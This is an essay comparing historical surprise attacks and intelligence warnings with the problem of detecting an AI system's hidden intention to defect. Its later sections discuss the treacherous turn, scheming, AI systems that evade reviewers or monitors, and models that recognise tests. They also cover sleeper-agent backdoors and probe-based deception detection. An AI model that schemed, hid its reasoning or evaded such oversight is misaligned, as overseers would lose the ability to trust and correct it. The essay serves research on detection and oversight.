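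A Japanese report about water settled the argument over whether AF, the target named in Japanese messages, was Midway. In the usual story, the codebreakers in Hawaii used an undersea cable, which the Japanese could not overhear, to tell the Midway garrison to complain by open radio that it was running out of fresh water. Soon afterwards the Americans decoded a Japanese intelligence report that AF had only enough water for two weeks. United States Cryptologic History finds no direct evidence that the ruse happened this way, but the Japanese report is in the files. The report was excellent evidence because it was very likely if AF was Midway and very unlikely otherwise. But Nimitz and King had agreed on Midway by 16 May, so it came too late to drive the main decision. It mainly convinced people in Washington who had not yet agreed.

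Nimitz could ignore the doubts in Washington because he received the decoded messages directly and had his own officers to interpret them. Around 20 May, during a dispute about which Japanese admiral commanded the northern forces, Admiral Turner, still the Navy's chief of war plans, told the codebreakers in Washington to assume that "Admiral Turner's views are correct". If Nimitz had depended on estimates Turner had approved, he might have had a much less accurate picture.

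General Delos Emmons, who commanded the Army in Hawaii, objected for a better reason. He warned Nimitz to plan for what the Japanese could do, which included attacking Oahu, rather than what they seemed to intend. Nimitz assigned a captain to argue against the codebreakers' conclusions at every opportunity, but heard nothing that changed his mind. Emmons apologised after the battle.

Rear Admiral Robert Theobald, who had to defend Alaska, rejected intelligence from the same codebreakers. They told him that one Japanese group was heading for the island of Kiska and another possibly for Attu. Theobald suspected that the Japanese had planted the story to draw him west, and put his main force 400 miles south of Kodiak. The Japanese occupied both islands a few days later. Theobald's fear was reasonable, since false radio traffic had helped hide the carriers in 1941, but Nimitz had considered the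 same possibility and judged it unlikely.

The Japanese also had some warning. Their radio analysts noticed that 72 of 180 messages from Pearl Harbor were marked urgent and suspected that an American force was at sea. Admiral Yamamoto did not pass this on to his carriers, either because he assumed they had heard it from Tokyo or because he would not break radio silence. Meanwhile, an American cruiser and a seaplane tender sailed around the Coral Sea exchanging the kind of messages that carriers send, and the Japanese concluded that a carrier force was still there. The four Japanese carriers therefore reached Midway without knowing that three American carriers were nearby, and American aircraft sank all four.

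The codebreakers naturally rated their own part highly. *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway* (Safford, 2020), which Safford wrote in 1944, credits them with giving Nimitz timely and accurate knowledge of Japan's plans. Safford was a poor witness about the "winds" message, but others support him on this point. At about the time of the battle, King told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that "disaster is probable" without such intelligence.

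### Did Sorge free the Siberian divisions?

Sorge's main task in Tokyo was to find out whether Japan would attack the Soviet Union. His best source was Hotsumi Ozaki, an adviser to the Japanese prime minister. Ozaki learned that a conference before the emperor on 2 July 1941 had decided to advance south, against Britain, the United States and the Dutch. On 12 July Sorge told Moscow that Japan would certainly join the war if the Red Army was defeated, but would otherwise stay neutral. On 23 August he reported that many Japanese soldiers were receiving short trousers, which suggested that they were going to the tropics.

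Oleson writes that this intelligence assured Moscow that its Siberian border was safe until at least the spring of 1942. The July telegram gave no such assurance. It made Japan's neutrality depend on how the Red Army fared, and the Red Army was then retreating along most of the front. The short trousers were better evidence, though they showed only where some of the soldiers were going.

Judging by the troop movements, Sorge also deserves less credit than he usually gets. The Soviet Union moved 28 divisions west from its eastern and central regions between 23 June and the end of 1941. The historian Nigel Askey, whose work Oleson cites, finds that Sorge's ring could have influenced only the 14 that moved after July. Three left in September, five in October and six in November. Nine of the 14 came from the Far East and Transbaikal, the two commands facing the Japanese in Manchuria. The rest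 came from Central Asia, western Siberia and the Volga, where troops were not guarding against Japan. Sorge's reports may therefore have freed up to nine divisions, and these did not all go to Moscow. Askey notes that the eastern divisions ended up along the whole front from Finland to southern Ukraine, and considers it largely a myth that they stopped the Germans outside Moscow.

The dates fit both Sorge's reports and the German advance. Germany began its drive on Moscow around the start of October, and Stalin might then have risked weakening the east whatever he heard from Tokyo. The approach of the Siberian winter also made a Japanese attack less likely. Sorge may not have been Stalin's only good source, either. Christopher Andrew, a historian of Soviet intelligence, has argued that Soviet codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic telegrams that autumn and that these also mattered.

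Stalin at least initialled Sorge's July telegram, whereas he had dismissed an earlier warning from him with an insult. In *Roundtable 10-15* (Jervis, Dahl and colleagues, 2018), a discussion of a book by Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott, the political scientist Erik Dahl considers the evidence strong that Stalin made good use of intelligence before the Battle of Moscow. Another reviewer, Jeffrey Friedman, points out that judging that an attack will not come is different from judging that one will. Believing Sorge in June would also have meant taking precautions that Stalin thought might start a war, while believing him in the autumn let Stalin send troops where he badly needed them.

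### Ukraine in 2022

By October 2021 American intelligence agencies had concluded that Russia was planning a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In November President Biden sent William Burns, the director of the CIA, to Moscow to warn the Russians against it. In December American officials told reporters that the plan involved up to 175,000 troops. In January Burns told Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, that Russian forces meant to seize an airport outside Kyiv and use it to take the capital. That month the British government publicly named a Ukrainian politician whom it said Moscow was considering to lead a puppet government. Neither the American nor the British government has said exactly how it got its information.

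French and German intelligence could see the troops on the border but doubted that President Putin would use them for a full invasion. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that French analysts had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a monstrous cost and thought Russia had other options. They were right about the cost, but they took the folly of the invasion as evidence that it would not happen, which is another example of Handel's paradox. Many Europeans also remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began on 24 February and had to leave by road.

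It is harder to tell whether Zelensky believed the foreign warnings. In January he complained that they were causing panic and damaging the economy. He may have said this because he disbelieved them, or because he believed them and feared a run on the banks. He later told *The Washington Post* that repeating them to Ukrainians would have cost the country $7 billion a month and made it easier to conquer. Ukraine called up reservists only in the last days before the invasion, though its forces moved some aircraft and air defences shortly before the first missiles struck.

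The warning did not prevent the war, but it helped the United States and its allies prepare sanctions and arms deliveries, and it made Russia's pretexts less convincing. American officials judged Russia's intention correctly but overestimated its ability, expecting that Kyiv might fall within days. French officials were closer on Russia's ability but misjudged its intention.

### Kukliński and martial law in Poland

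Ryszard Kukliński, a colonel on the Polish general staff, spied for the CIA from 1972 and gave it tens of thousands of pages of Soviet and Polish military documents. In 1980 and 1981 he also helped plan martial law, which Poland's communist government meant to use to crush the independent trade union Solidarity, and he described the preparations to the CIA in detail. In early November 1981 he learned that his superiors knew of a leak, and the CIA smuggled him and his family out of the country. On the night of 12 to 13 December, General Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law and interned thousands of people. American officials had not warned Solidarity and were themselves unprepared.

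Kukliński had passed the plan for martial law to the Americans, but the final decision came after he left Poland. He could therefore tell them how the Polish army would impose it, but not when, or whether Jaruzelski would go through with it. That does not fully explain the surprise, because the Americans could question Kukliński throughout the five weeks between his escape and the start of martial law. His escape might also have suggested to Washington that the Polish government would want to act soon.

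Douglas MacEachin, a former senior CIA official, later found that American officials were preoccupied with a possible Soviet invasion and doubted that Polish leaders would use their own forces. The CIA also limited Kukliński's reports to very few readers to protect him. Much of his reporting therefore reached people who were watching for a Soviet invasion, and many of the analysts who might have corrected them never saw it.

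Kukliński had contributed to the fear of a Soviet invasion. In December 1980 he reported that Soviet, East German and Czechoslovak divisions were preparing to enter Poland under cover of an exercise. President Carter publicly warned Moscow, and the troops did not come. Historians disagree about whether the Soviet leaders had decided to invade, so Kukliński's report may have helped prevent an invasion, or it may have been a false alarm.

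### Are intelligence failures inevitable?

Betts (1978) argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence is ambiguous, analysts and leaders are ambivalent about it, and reforms decay once the disaster that prompted them fades. Better organisation cannot remove these problems, and most remedies create new ones. For example, an agency that always plans for the worst will raise many false alarms. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who retired in 1950 after 47 years of hearing predictions of war. The official had denied every one of them, and he said, "I was only wrong twice." Those two mistakes were the world wars, but he was still right more often than the colleagues who kept worrying.

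In this article, as in his later work, Betts blamed leaders more than analysts for the major failures. If he was right, more spies and codebreakers would do little to prevent such failures.

Ariel Levite, an Israeli scholar, challenged this view in his 1987 book *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises*. He compared Pearl Harbor with Midway and concluded that the Americans lacked high-quality evidence before Pearl Harbor, but got it before Midway and used it. On his account, victims seldom ignore really good warnings, and many of the warnings historians accuse them of ignoring were poor. Levite's account fits Kahn's argument that no message named Pearl Harbor.

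In *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy*, Betts (1989) objected to comparing 1942 with Pearl Harbor. In 1942 the Americans were already at war with Japan and knew it would attack somewhere. Before Pearl Harbor they also had to judge whether Japan would attack the United States at all, and their leaders had political reasons to avoid moving first. Success in the middle of a war is therefore a poor guide to how leaders will treat equally good evidence in peacetime.

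This is a strong objection, but being at war isn't enough to make leaders listen. Bar-Joseph and McDermott's book compares pairs of events within the same war. In October 1973, six days after the surprise attack on Yom Kippur, Israeli leaders were warned that Egypt was about to launch a new offensive. They believed the warning, put aside plans for a ceasefire and defeated the attack. In Korea in 1950, by contrast, General Douglas MacArthur's forces captured Chinese soldiers, but his intelligence chief first insisted that they were North Koreans and later that the Chinese in Korea were only volunteers. The large Chinese intervention that followed was the Americans' second surprise of the war.

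Levite's argument also depends on what counts as high-quality evidence. Many of the warnings to Stalin were hearsay and might not qualify. The Hamas plan that Israel obtained in 2022 and Kukliński's reports were genuine and accurate, but neither gave a date. Excluding such material because it lacked a date would be a demanding but clear standard, while excluding it because nobody acted on it would make the argument circular. Theobald is a problem for Levite either way, because he had intelligence giving the date and the probable islands and still thought it was a trick.

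Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), agrees with Levite that the quality of the evidence matters and with Betts that leaders often will not listen. He argues that preventing surprise requires precise warning of a particular attack and a decision-maker willing to act on it. General warnings that an enemy is hostile rarely help, and neither do more imaginative analysts.

Dahl compared failures with successes. He began with Pearl Harbor and Midway, then tested the result on nine other cases, from the Korean War to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. For terrorism, he compared the 1998 bombings of American embassies in East Africa and the attacks of 11 September 2001 with a 1993 plot against New York that the authorities stopped. He also compiled a list of unsuccessful plots against American targets from 1987 to 2012.

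Air University Press' *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, a review of Dahl's book, calls the nine test cases the book's weakest part. It says Dahl treats them cursorily and from an American point of view. On the 1973 war, he discusses why American analysts missed the attack but not how Israel's leaders treated their own intelligence, which is one of the best available tests of his theory. Marwan's last warning was precise and Golda Meir acted on it, but it arrived too late to do more than limit the damage.

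Another review, Strategic Studies Quarterly's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, questions whether the military and terrorist cases belong together. Commanders are used to acting on incomplete information if they trust its source, but police officers need a case that will stand up in court, so they may set aside a vague report. The need for precise warning may therefore be partly specific to law enforcement.

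Dahl's advice to governments is more useful than his two requirements, which can seem obvious. He thinks governments should collect more precise intelligence and build trust between intelligence officers and the leaders they serve, rather than expect analysts to guess an attack from scattered clues. Midway only partly supports him. The Americans did have precise messages, but they could read only fragments of the traffic, and Rochefort, Layton and others spent weeks working out the target and date from those fragments.

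### Prevented attacks leave little trace

All three authors worked with a biased set of cases, because successful surprise attacks lead to inquiries, memoirs and opened archives, while attacks that were called off seldom do. War Room, a US Army War College podcast on which Betts appeared, says thwarted attacks are far more common than successful ones but less noticed. That is plausible, but nobody has a reliable count.

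Scholars made the bias worse by studying mainly the failures. Robert Jervis, who introduces the discussion in which Dahl and Friedman appear, admits that he had urged others to study successes too but had not done so. A factor found in every failure may be just as common among successes. Wohlstetter, for example, found a great deal of noise before Pearl Harbor, but there was also a great deal before Midway, along with quarrelling departments, mistaken estimates and a serious risk of deception. Noise can still make failure more likely without making it certain.

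The bias affects the three theories differently. Betts claims only that some failures are inevitable, so no number of successes would disprove him. He does not claim to know how often they occur, and we cannot work out the rate from a list of famous disasters. Levite compared only one failure with one success, and the code, the commander, the state of war and the memory of a recent disaster had all changed between them. Any of these changes could explain why the Americans did better.

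Dahl's larger sample is an improvement, but it is likely to exaggerate the value of precise tips. A terrorist plot betrayed by an informant enters the record because arrests and a trial follow, but often nobody hears of a plot abandoned because embassy guards looked alert. General warnings may have prevented many attacks this way, and few of those attacks would appear in Dahl's list.

Bar-Joseph and McDermott's pairs are also biased, because every war they chose began with a surprise attack. Keren Yarhi-Milo, another reviewer in Jervis and colleagues, asks whether their conclusions apply to leaders who have not just been surprised. Nimitz took command after a disaster and Meir had lived through one a week earlier, so both had unusually good reasons to listen to warnings. Most governments that receive a warning in peacetime have not recently been through a disaster like these.

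The successes show that a victim can read an enemy's plan in time, believe it and act on it, even with partial access and strong disagreement among its own officials. They cannot show how often this happens or how much each cause contributes. The most useful comparisons for weighing causes are between cases that differ as little as possible. Nimitz and Theobald served in the same navy and learned of the same Japanese offensive from the same codebreakers in the same weeks. Nimitz believed the codebreakers and Theobald did not, so the quality of the intelligence cannot fully explain the difference.

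## Where could an AI system's intention to defect be read, and where might it be missing?

An AI system might cooperate with its overseers while they could still stop it, then turn against them once it expected to succeed. This would be a surprise attack on people with a kind of inside access, because overseers can examine the system's internal workings as well as its behavior. Their chance of being warned depends first on whether the system forms a plan before it attacks and whether that plan passes through a channel someone is reading.

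### The treacherous turn and scheming

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the danger a "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, excerpted in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. A weak AI behaves cooperatively, and its behaviour improves as it gets smarter. Its developers conclude that smarter systems are safer. They test the AI in a closed environment, like the results and release it. When the AI is strong enough, it strikes without warning.

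Bostrom gives more than one route to this outcome. The AI may behave well in order to build up strength, or it may have no hostile plan at first. Suppose its goal is to make its sponsor happy. For a long time the only way to do that is to be helpful and earn money, so it does both. Then it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Someone who had read the AI perfectly until that day would have found only a wish to please the sponsor.

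*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines deliberate defection. Training adjusts a model (the program at the core of an AI system) so that its behaviour scores better. A schemer is a model that scores well in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. It must understand that it is in training, care about outcomes after the scored work ends, and conclude that behaving well now will help bring them about. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model somewhat better than humans and trained by the standard methods of the time.

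That figure is a personal judgment. The main argument for it is that many different goals would make scheming worthwhile, so training could easily produce one of them. But scheming may not be worthwhile after all, because training might change the model's goals even if it behaves well, and a schemer has to put effort into calculations that an honest model can skip.

### Comparisons with espionage

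Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, compares an AI system inside an intelligence agency to a trusted officer who turns out to be a spy. Aldrich Ames passed polygraph tests at the CIA while working for Moscow. Routine monitoring never caught Robert Hanssen at the FBI; evidence from a Russian source exposed him. Both men understood the checks on them and could influence what the checks found. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* similarly argues that an AI with the wrong goals inside a government agency can pose a risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of a human insider.

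Other authors have borrowed warning methods from intelligence work. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt "indications and warning", the practice of watching for a prepared list of signs. The Institute for Security and Technology, which published their report, sets out five levels of alarm, starting with normal operation and no signs. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes using open-source intelligence to spot AI systems already acting outside human control.

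Graves also discusses the 1973 war, but to illustrate a different danger, that an AI which sorts and summarises reports could mislead analysts as Israel's "concept" did. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a work of safety engineering, offers a closer parallel to 1973. It describes overseers who believe that tests before release have verified a system's good intentions, when the system has recognised the tests and behaved accordingly. It also describes overseers who underestimate what the system can do, as Israel underestimated what Hamas could do in 2023.

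Counterintelligence focuses on catching an insider who already has something to hide. Pearl Harbor raises the earlier question of whether the plan would pass through the monitored channel at all.

### Four things to inspect

Overseers of a large language model can inspect its weights, internal activity, written reasoning and behaviour.

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that are set during training and normally stay fixed while the model is in use. They determine how the model responds to any input, so a tendency to defect must be in them somehow. But they need not contain a plan, just as a general's education need not contain the orders for a particular battle. Carlsmith also raises the possibility that a schemer could store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of working it out each time. Further training might then remove the goal that led to the conclusion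 but preserve the conclusion itself.

Internal activity consists of the numbers that the model computes from its weights and the text in front of it, anew for each word or fragment it produces. A plan would be present in these numbers whenever the model was using it. Carlsmith's schemer has to keep checking whether a real chance to escape has come, and overseers could look for that checking, though it may take up very little of the computation. In a rough calculation, Carlsmith imagines a model that can take 10,000 steps in sequence for each input and needs ten of them, or 0.1 per cent, to decide to play along.

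Written reasoning, also called the chain of thought, is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. It is by far the easiest channel to read, but a plan appears there only if the model puts it into words.

Behaviour is the least promising place to look for an AI system's intention to defect if the system is waiting for its chance. Carlsmith compares such a system to a spy in the Manhattan Project. A spy who only pretends to be loyal can act exactly like a loyal employee, but one who sabotages the work has to avoid being caught every time. A model would similarly risk exposure if it undermined its overseers early, and could avoid that risk by waiting.

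### A tendency with no plan behind it

A system may have only a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) discusses an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a designer of chess programs complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark predicted the program's play well, although nothing in the program corresponded to it.

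Cummins explains how this could happen. Suppose a chess program considers its pieces from lowest value to highest and moves the first one that has a move scoring at least 5. The programmer chose this order to hold the queen back. But the program scores moves by how aggressive they are, because the programmer was thinking of the later stages of the game. The scores here are invented.

| Piece, in the order considered | Best score in the opening | Best score in the middle game |
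|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 1 | 3 |
| Knight | 3 | 6 |
| Bishop | 4 | 7 |
| Rook | No legal move | 5 |
| Queen | 6 | 8 |
| **Piece the program moves** | **Queen** | **Knight** |

Someone who searched the program before the game would find the order of the pieces, the rating rule and the pass mark of 5. They would not find an intention to bring out the queen, because the program has none until the opening position causes the lesser pieces to fail. An inspector could still discover the tendency by playing the program through a hundred openings, or by understanding the rating rule well enough to predict the result. In another of Cummins's versions, good opponents force the queen out by threatening the knights, so even an inspector who understood the program perfectly would also need to know how its opponents play.

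An AI system could be dangerous in the same way if it always takes whichever available action it predicts will do most for its goal. As long as the best actions are all honest, it behaves honestly and has nothing to conceal. If new powers make a harmful action the best one, it takes that action. Bostrom's AI with the happy sponsor works this way. Its defection would be harder to detect in advance than Sadat's attack, because Sadat already meant to fight in the months before he chose a date, and a well-placed agent could have reported that intention.

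Tendencies like this have arisen without anyone designing them. According to *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception*, the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying the evolution of simulated organisms in 2000 and wanted to limit how fast they replicated. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Organisms evolved that stopped replicating in the test environment and started again on release. They were too simple to intend anything. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* describes the deception as a property of "the environment and its overseer" more than of the organisms.

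### Steps that each look innocent

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, describes a harder case in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023). Responding to researchers who hoped to train AI systems not to deceive, he imagines an AI that has had this training. Whenever it begins to think about deceiving anyone, an internal mechanism cuts the thought off.

An AI is sending experiments to a biology laboratory. Part of it checks the instructions for problems and notices that long ones lead to delays. The delays occur because people are reviewing the instructions, but the AI cannot consider this, because it has learned to cut off deceptive thoughts, including thoughts about getting round reviewers. It therefore treats the delays as an ordinary obstacle. When it keeps getting stuck, another part of it tries a method that has helped with other stalled problems: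 it restates the problem abstractly as a network of points and connections. The mechanism that cuts off deceptive thoughts has never had to operate on such networks. The AI solves the abstract problem, and the solution turns out to be a way of sending instructions that attracts less review.

Checking for flaws, investigating delays and looking at a problem from another angle are all part of being intelligent, so developers cannot train these habits away without crippling the system. Soares traces the problem to a fact outside the AI, which is that deceiving the operators would serve its goal. A system that is good at finding useful facts will tend to find that one too. Developers could build an AI whose goals deception would not serve. Or they could ensure that it never combines its habits in this way, which Soares thinks would take a much deeper understanding of its thinking than developers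 expect to need.

Soares calls the story fanciful and does not expect real systems to think like this. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, commented on a draft and asked why the AI would come up with something as exotic as an abstract network when a more mundane way around its training might be easier to find. Soares agreed that this was a fair question. Xu also pointed out that many researchers want to train an AI to report its own thinking faithfully, not just penalise deception. Soares replied that an AI could learn to give honest reports in training and still not care about giving them once it became more capable.

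The story is a stronger argument against training deception away than for the claim that there would be nothing to read. The abstract network includes a point for each operator and a number for how carefully that operator tends to check. An overseer who understood the network would immediately see that it was about the reviewers. The detector misses it because it recognizes only the form that deception used to take, much as American analysts in 1941 still expected Japan to follow its old naval strategy.

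### Sincere text that leaves things out

A model's written reasoning could contain no false statements and still fail as a warning. Like the telegrams of Japan's ambassador in Washington, it may be sincere but incomplete. Graves points out that language models process information as numerical patterns and that their visible reasoning is not the same as this internal process. A model that explains how it repaired a piece of software may describe every step correctly but omit whatever led it to prefer that repair to another.

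An omission can also be deliberate, and the text alone will not show whether it was. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, an essay on interpretability, argues that a system would need to hide its reasoning if someone were monitoring the text for deceit, but that it could deceive strategically without a separate step of reflecting on its goals and hiding those reflections. Overseers who search the text for a confession may therefore be looking for reasoning that never took place.

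An AI system's intention to defect is probably easier to read when the plan is long. A defection that took weeks and involved many dependent steps would be hard to carry out without notes of some kind, and overseers might find them. A single harmful choice, made when an opportunity turned up, could leave no statement of the intention in anything the system wrote.

### Powers that no spy service had

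In other respects overseers are much better placed than any intelligence agency. Graves notes that people can pause an AI model, copy it, probe its weights and test its behaviour at scale, none of which they can do to a human officer.

Historians of surprise attacks have only a few dozen cases, which differ in many ways, and they cannot replay September 1973 with one fact changed. Overseers can copy and rerun an AI model, so they can give it the same task a thousand times and vary one detail, such as whether it has reason to think that anyone is watching. They can also question several copies separately and compare the answers.

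Overseers can also stage opportunities for a model to act on its hidden goals. Carlsmith distinguishes traps, which fool a model into believing it could get away with something, from honest tests, which make it a real offer. An honest test might give a possible schemer generous resources in a secure environment, in the hope that it would rather pursue its true goals there than keep waiting. Carlsmith compares the schemer's position to planning a coup in a police state whose agents constantly try to lure people into crimes. A schemer that acts too soon gives its overseers proof of its intentions. Traps could be useful even when they catch nothing, because a schemer that waits until it is certain keeps working for its overseers, perhaps on the research that will expose it.

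Overseers can also record every number the model computes. The model cannot compute anything without producing internal activity, so it has no equivalent of the radio silence that Japan's carriers could keep.

But those numbers have no labels. The Japanese naval code concealed Japanese sentences, which the Americans could read once they had broken enough of it. A model's internal numbers are not disguised text, so there may be no original message to recover. The codebreakers could also check their readings against the world, as they did with the report of a water shortage at Midway. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what a model represents and computes, often have no such check for intentions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that testing a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive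 or honest, and that researchers do not yet have the examples they need.

A model may also recognise a staged opportunity. Carlsmith sets out the pessimistic argument that overseers can never safely test what they most want to know, which is what a model will do when it really can seize control. They have to use imitations, and a model cleverer than they are may notice. Carlsmith considers this a serious obstacle but not a decisive one, since telling a real opportunity from a good imitation could be difficult and would take the model effort.

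Training can also make the evidence less reliable. Soares warns that if developers penalise a model whenever a tool detects a deceptive thought, they may get a model whose deception the tool can't detect. The Japanese changed their ciphers to keep foreigners out, but the overseers' own training could hide a model's deception without the model intending it. As a partial remedy, Carlsmith suggests keeping written reasoning away from the process that assigns rewards, so that a model gains nothing by making the text look good.

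### Can interpretability reveal an intention?

The best reason for optimism is that strategic deception takes a lot of computation, all of which overseers can record. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* lists abilities that a system would probably need, including a picture of the world, an understanding of what it is itself, a grasp of what the people around it believe, and lasting goals. A schemer has to use these abilities together, repeatedly, while it decides how to behave. Some internal patterns are also simple to find, such as the "refusal direction" the essay mentions, a single pattern that reliably triggers a model's refusal to answer. If something equally simple accompanied the decision to mislead someone, a probe (a small classifier trained on internal activity) could detect it. Researchers could start before a real schemer appears, because systems use the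 component abilities all the time in ordinary operation.

The same essay also makes the best case that an intention to defect might not be readable. "Intending to deceive", like "wanting to win", describes a whole system and may not match any one thing inside it. A chess computer that searches through possible moves can work out that one move is better than another, but that knowledge lies in the search as a whole, so there is no single place to read it. The essay compares this to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the University is. Even when a model represents something explicitly, it may do so in several ways, and a probe trained on one would miss the others.

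Ryle's visitor, who cannot find the University in any one building, could still tell whether it is term time by looking at enough of them. Similarly, an intention spread across millions of numbers could be detectable if it changed them in a consistent way, even if nobody could point to where it was. But someone would have to learn that pattern from known cases, and the shortage of labelled examples does the most harm at this step.

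The optimistic argument applies to a system that is scheming now, since it has to keep thinking about its situation. It is little help with a system that sincerely does its job and would defect only in circumstances it has never met. A probe for lies would detect nothing in such a system because the system isn't lying, so a negative result should hardly lower anyone's estimate of the danger. Staging those circumstances is more promising. If the model believed they were real, its disposition would become a plan while the overseers were recording, and they would also gain one of the labelled examples they lack.

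## How well do present methods detect deception inside AI models?

When researchers already know which of a model's statements are lies, the best detectors can now separate them from its honest statements with few mistakes. Researchers usually know because they told the model to lie, provoked it into lying or trained it to lie. They have very few clear examples of a model deceiving people for reasons of its own, so it is hard to say how well any detector would work in such a case. Meanwhile, the text models write while reasoning is becoming less informative.

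### Training and testing a probe

A language model reads and writes text in fragments called tokens. At each token, every layer of the model produces a list of several thousand numbers. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, takes the list from one layer at one token, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

Here the *h*s are the model's internal numbers, and the *w*s and *b* belong to the probe. Building the probe takes four steps.

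1. Researchers collect transcripts in which the model is honest and others in which it is deceptive, and label each one.
2. They run every transcript through the model and record its internal activity.
3. They adjust the probe's weights until deceptive transcripts score high and honest ones score low. The model itself does not change.
4. They try the probe on labelled transcripts it has not seen, preferably of a different kind.

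The usual measure is the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 50 per cent and a perfect probe gives 100. Suppose three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest statements score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 89 per cent. Anyone using the probe must also choose an alarm threshold. A threshold of 0.6 would catch two of the three lies with no false alarms, while a threshold of 0.3 would catch all three but give one false alarm.

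All these figures depend on the labels. If the transcripts labeled "deceptive" are really stories about liars, training will fit the probe to whatever distinguishes such stories. The probe will still get an excellent score on further stories, and only a test on real deception would reveal the mistake.

### Planted triggers and a planted objective

In early experiments, researchers planted the bad behaviour themselves so that they could label it reliably. In January 2024 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described "sleeper agents", models they had trained to misbehave only when a trigger appeared. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave 2024.

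That April, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that they could predict when these models would misbehave, using hardly any training data. They asked a model whether it was doing something dangerous, supplied the answers "yes" and "no", and took the difference between the model's internal activity for the two answers. They then measured how far its activity on a new prompt lay in the same direction. The predictions had an AUROC above 99 per cent, although the question mentioned neither the trigger nor the security flaws.

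The deception may have been easier to detect because the researchers had planted it. They had trained the models to respond very differently to two kinds of prompt, which could have produced an unusually strong signal in the models' internal activity. Smith and colleagues also question whether such a model is strategically deceiving anyone, since its response may only be a conditioned reflex.

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published a harder exercise, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model on invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws in the systems that score AI answers during training, then trained it to exploit such flaws and not to admit doing so. Four teams had three days to find this hidden objective. Three succeeded, using interpretability, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could converse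 with the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed.

The result is good evidence that inside access helps. But the teams knew there was something to find, and the objective came from documents that described it plainly. If an objective arose by accident in training, there would be no such documents to search.

### What would count as a known case of deception?

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind want labelled examples of strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to bring something about. They compare it with simpler forms in animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its body and cannot stop doing so. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play gives its owner a false belief, but it may only have learned that whining opens doors. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, has a view about what the opponent thinks and would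 act differently if that view changed.

A researcher could test the dog by having its owner look sceptical and watching whether the dog tries something else. AI models are harder to classify. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers had trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have been concealing its bias on purpose, or it may have acquired a habit of describing some people harshly, and the summaries would look the same in either case.

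Role-play causes a similar difficulty. Developers train models to be honest assistants, so researchers who need examples of lying often place the model in a fictional scenario that calls for it. A model that makes false statements there may be playing a part, as an actor does, without intending to deceive. The scenario can also change what the model takes to be true, so a model that answers differently in an ordinary conversation may be honest both times.

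Despite these objections, researchers can label examples by changing one detail of a situation and checking whether the model's behaviour depends on what its audience believes. If it does, that is evidence of strategy. But labelling each example this way is slow, and a probe meant to recognise many kinds of deception may need thousands.

### Labels that a machine wrote

Some researchers have hoped to detect deception without labelled transcripts by using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as thousands of features, each ideally standing for one idea. A language model then reads the texts that activate each feature and writes a label for it. If a feature is labelled "deception", an overseer could in principle just watch that feature.

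DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested this with a game adapted from *Secret Hitler*, in which players belong to secret teams. Each model received an invented record of earlier rounds and learned that it was the hidden leader of one team. The other players then demanded to know which team it was on. The model would probably lose if it told the truth, and nobody enforced the rule against lying. All 38 models lied at least once.

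The researchers examined the internal features of only a few of these models. In Google's Gemma model, features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation", among others, stayed inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. In Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, they tried to change the behaviour by turning up or down more than a hundred features whose labels concerned deception, but the model kept lying. Turning down a feature for bananas, by contrast, did stop it from mentioning bananas.

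The 38 models are weaker evidence than they might seem. Each played only 2 to 30 times, and "at least once" is an easy criterion to meet. They were also playing a game in which lying is the normal way to win, so this is the role-play that Smith and colleagues warn about. The features may therefore have failed because the models had no real intention to deceive. Still, the models plainly stated falsehoods about their roles, and someone relying on a feature labelled "deception" would expect it to respond to that. The safest conclusion is that an automatic label describes the texts that activated the feature when it was labelled, and may not reliably describe anything else.

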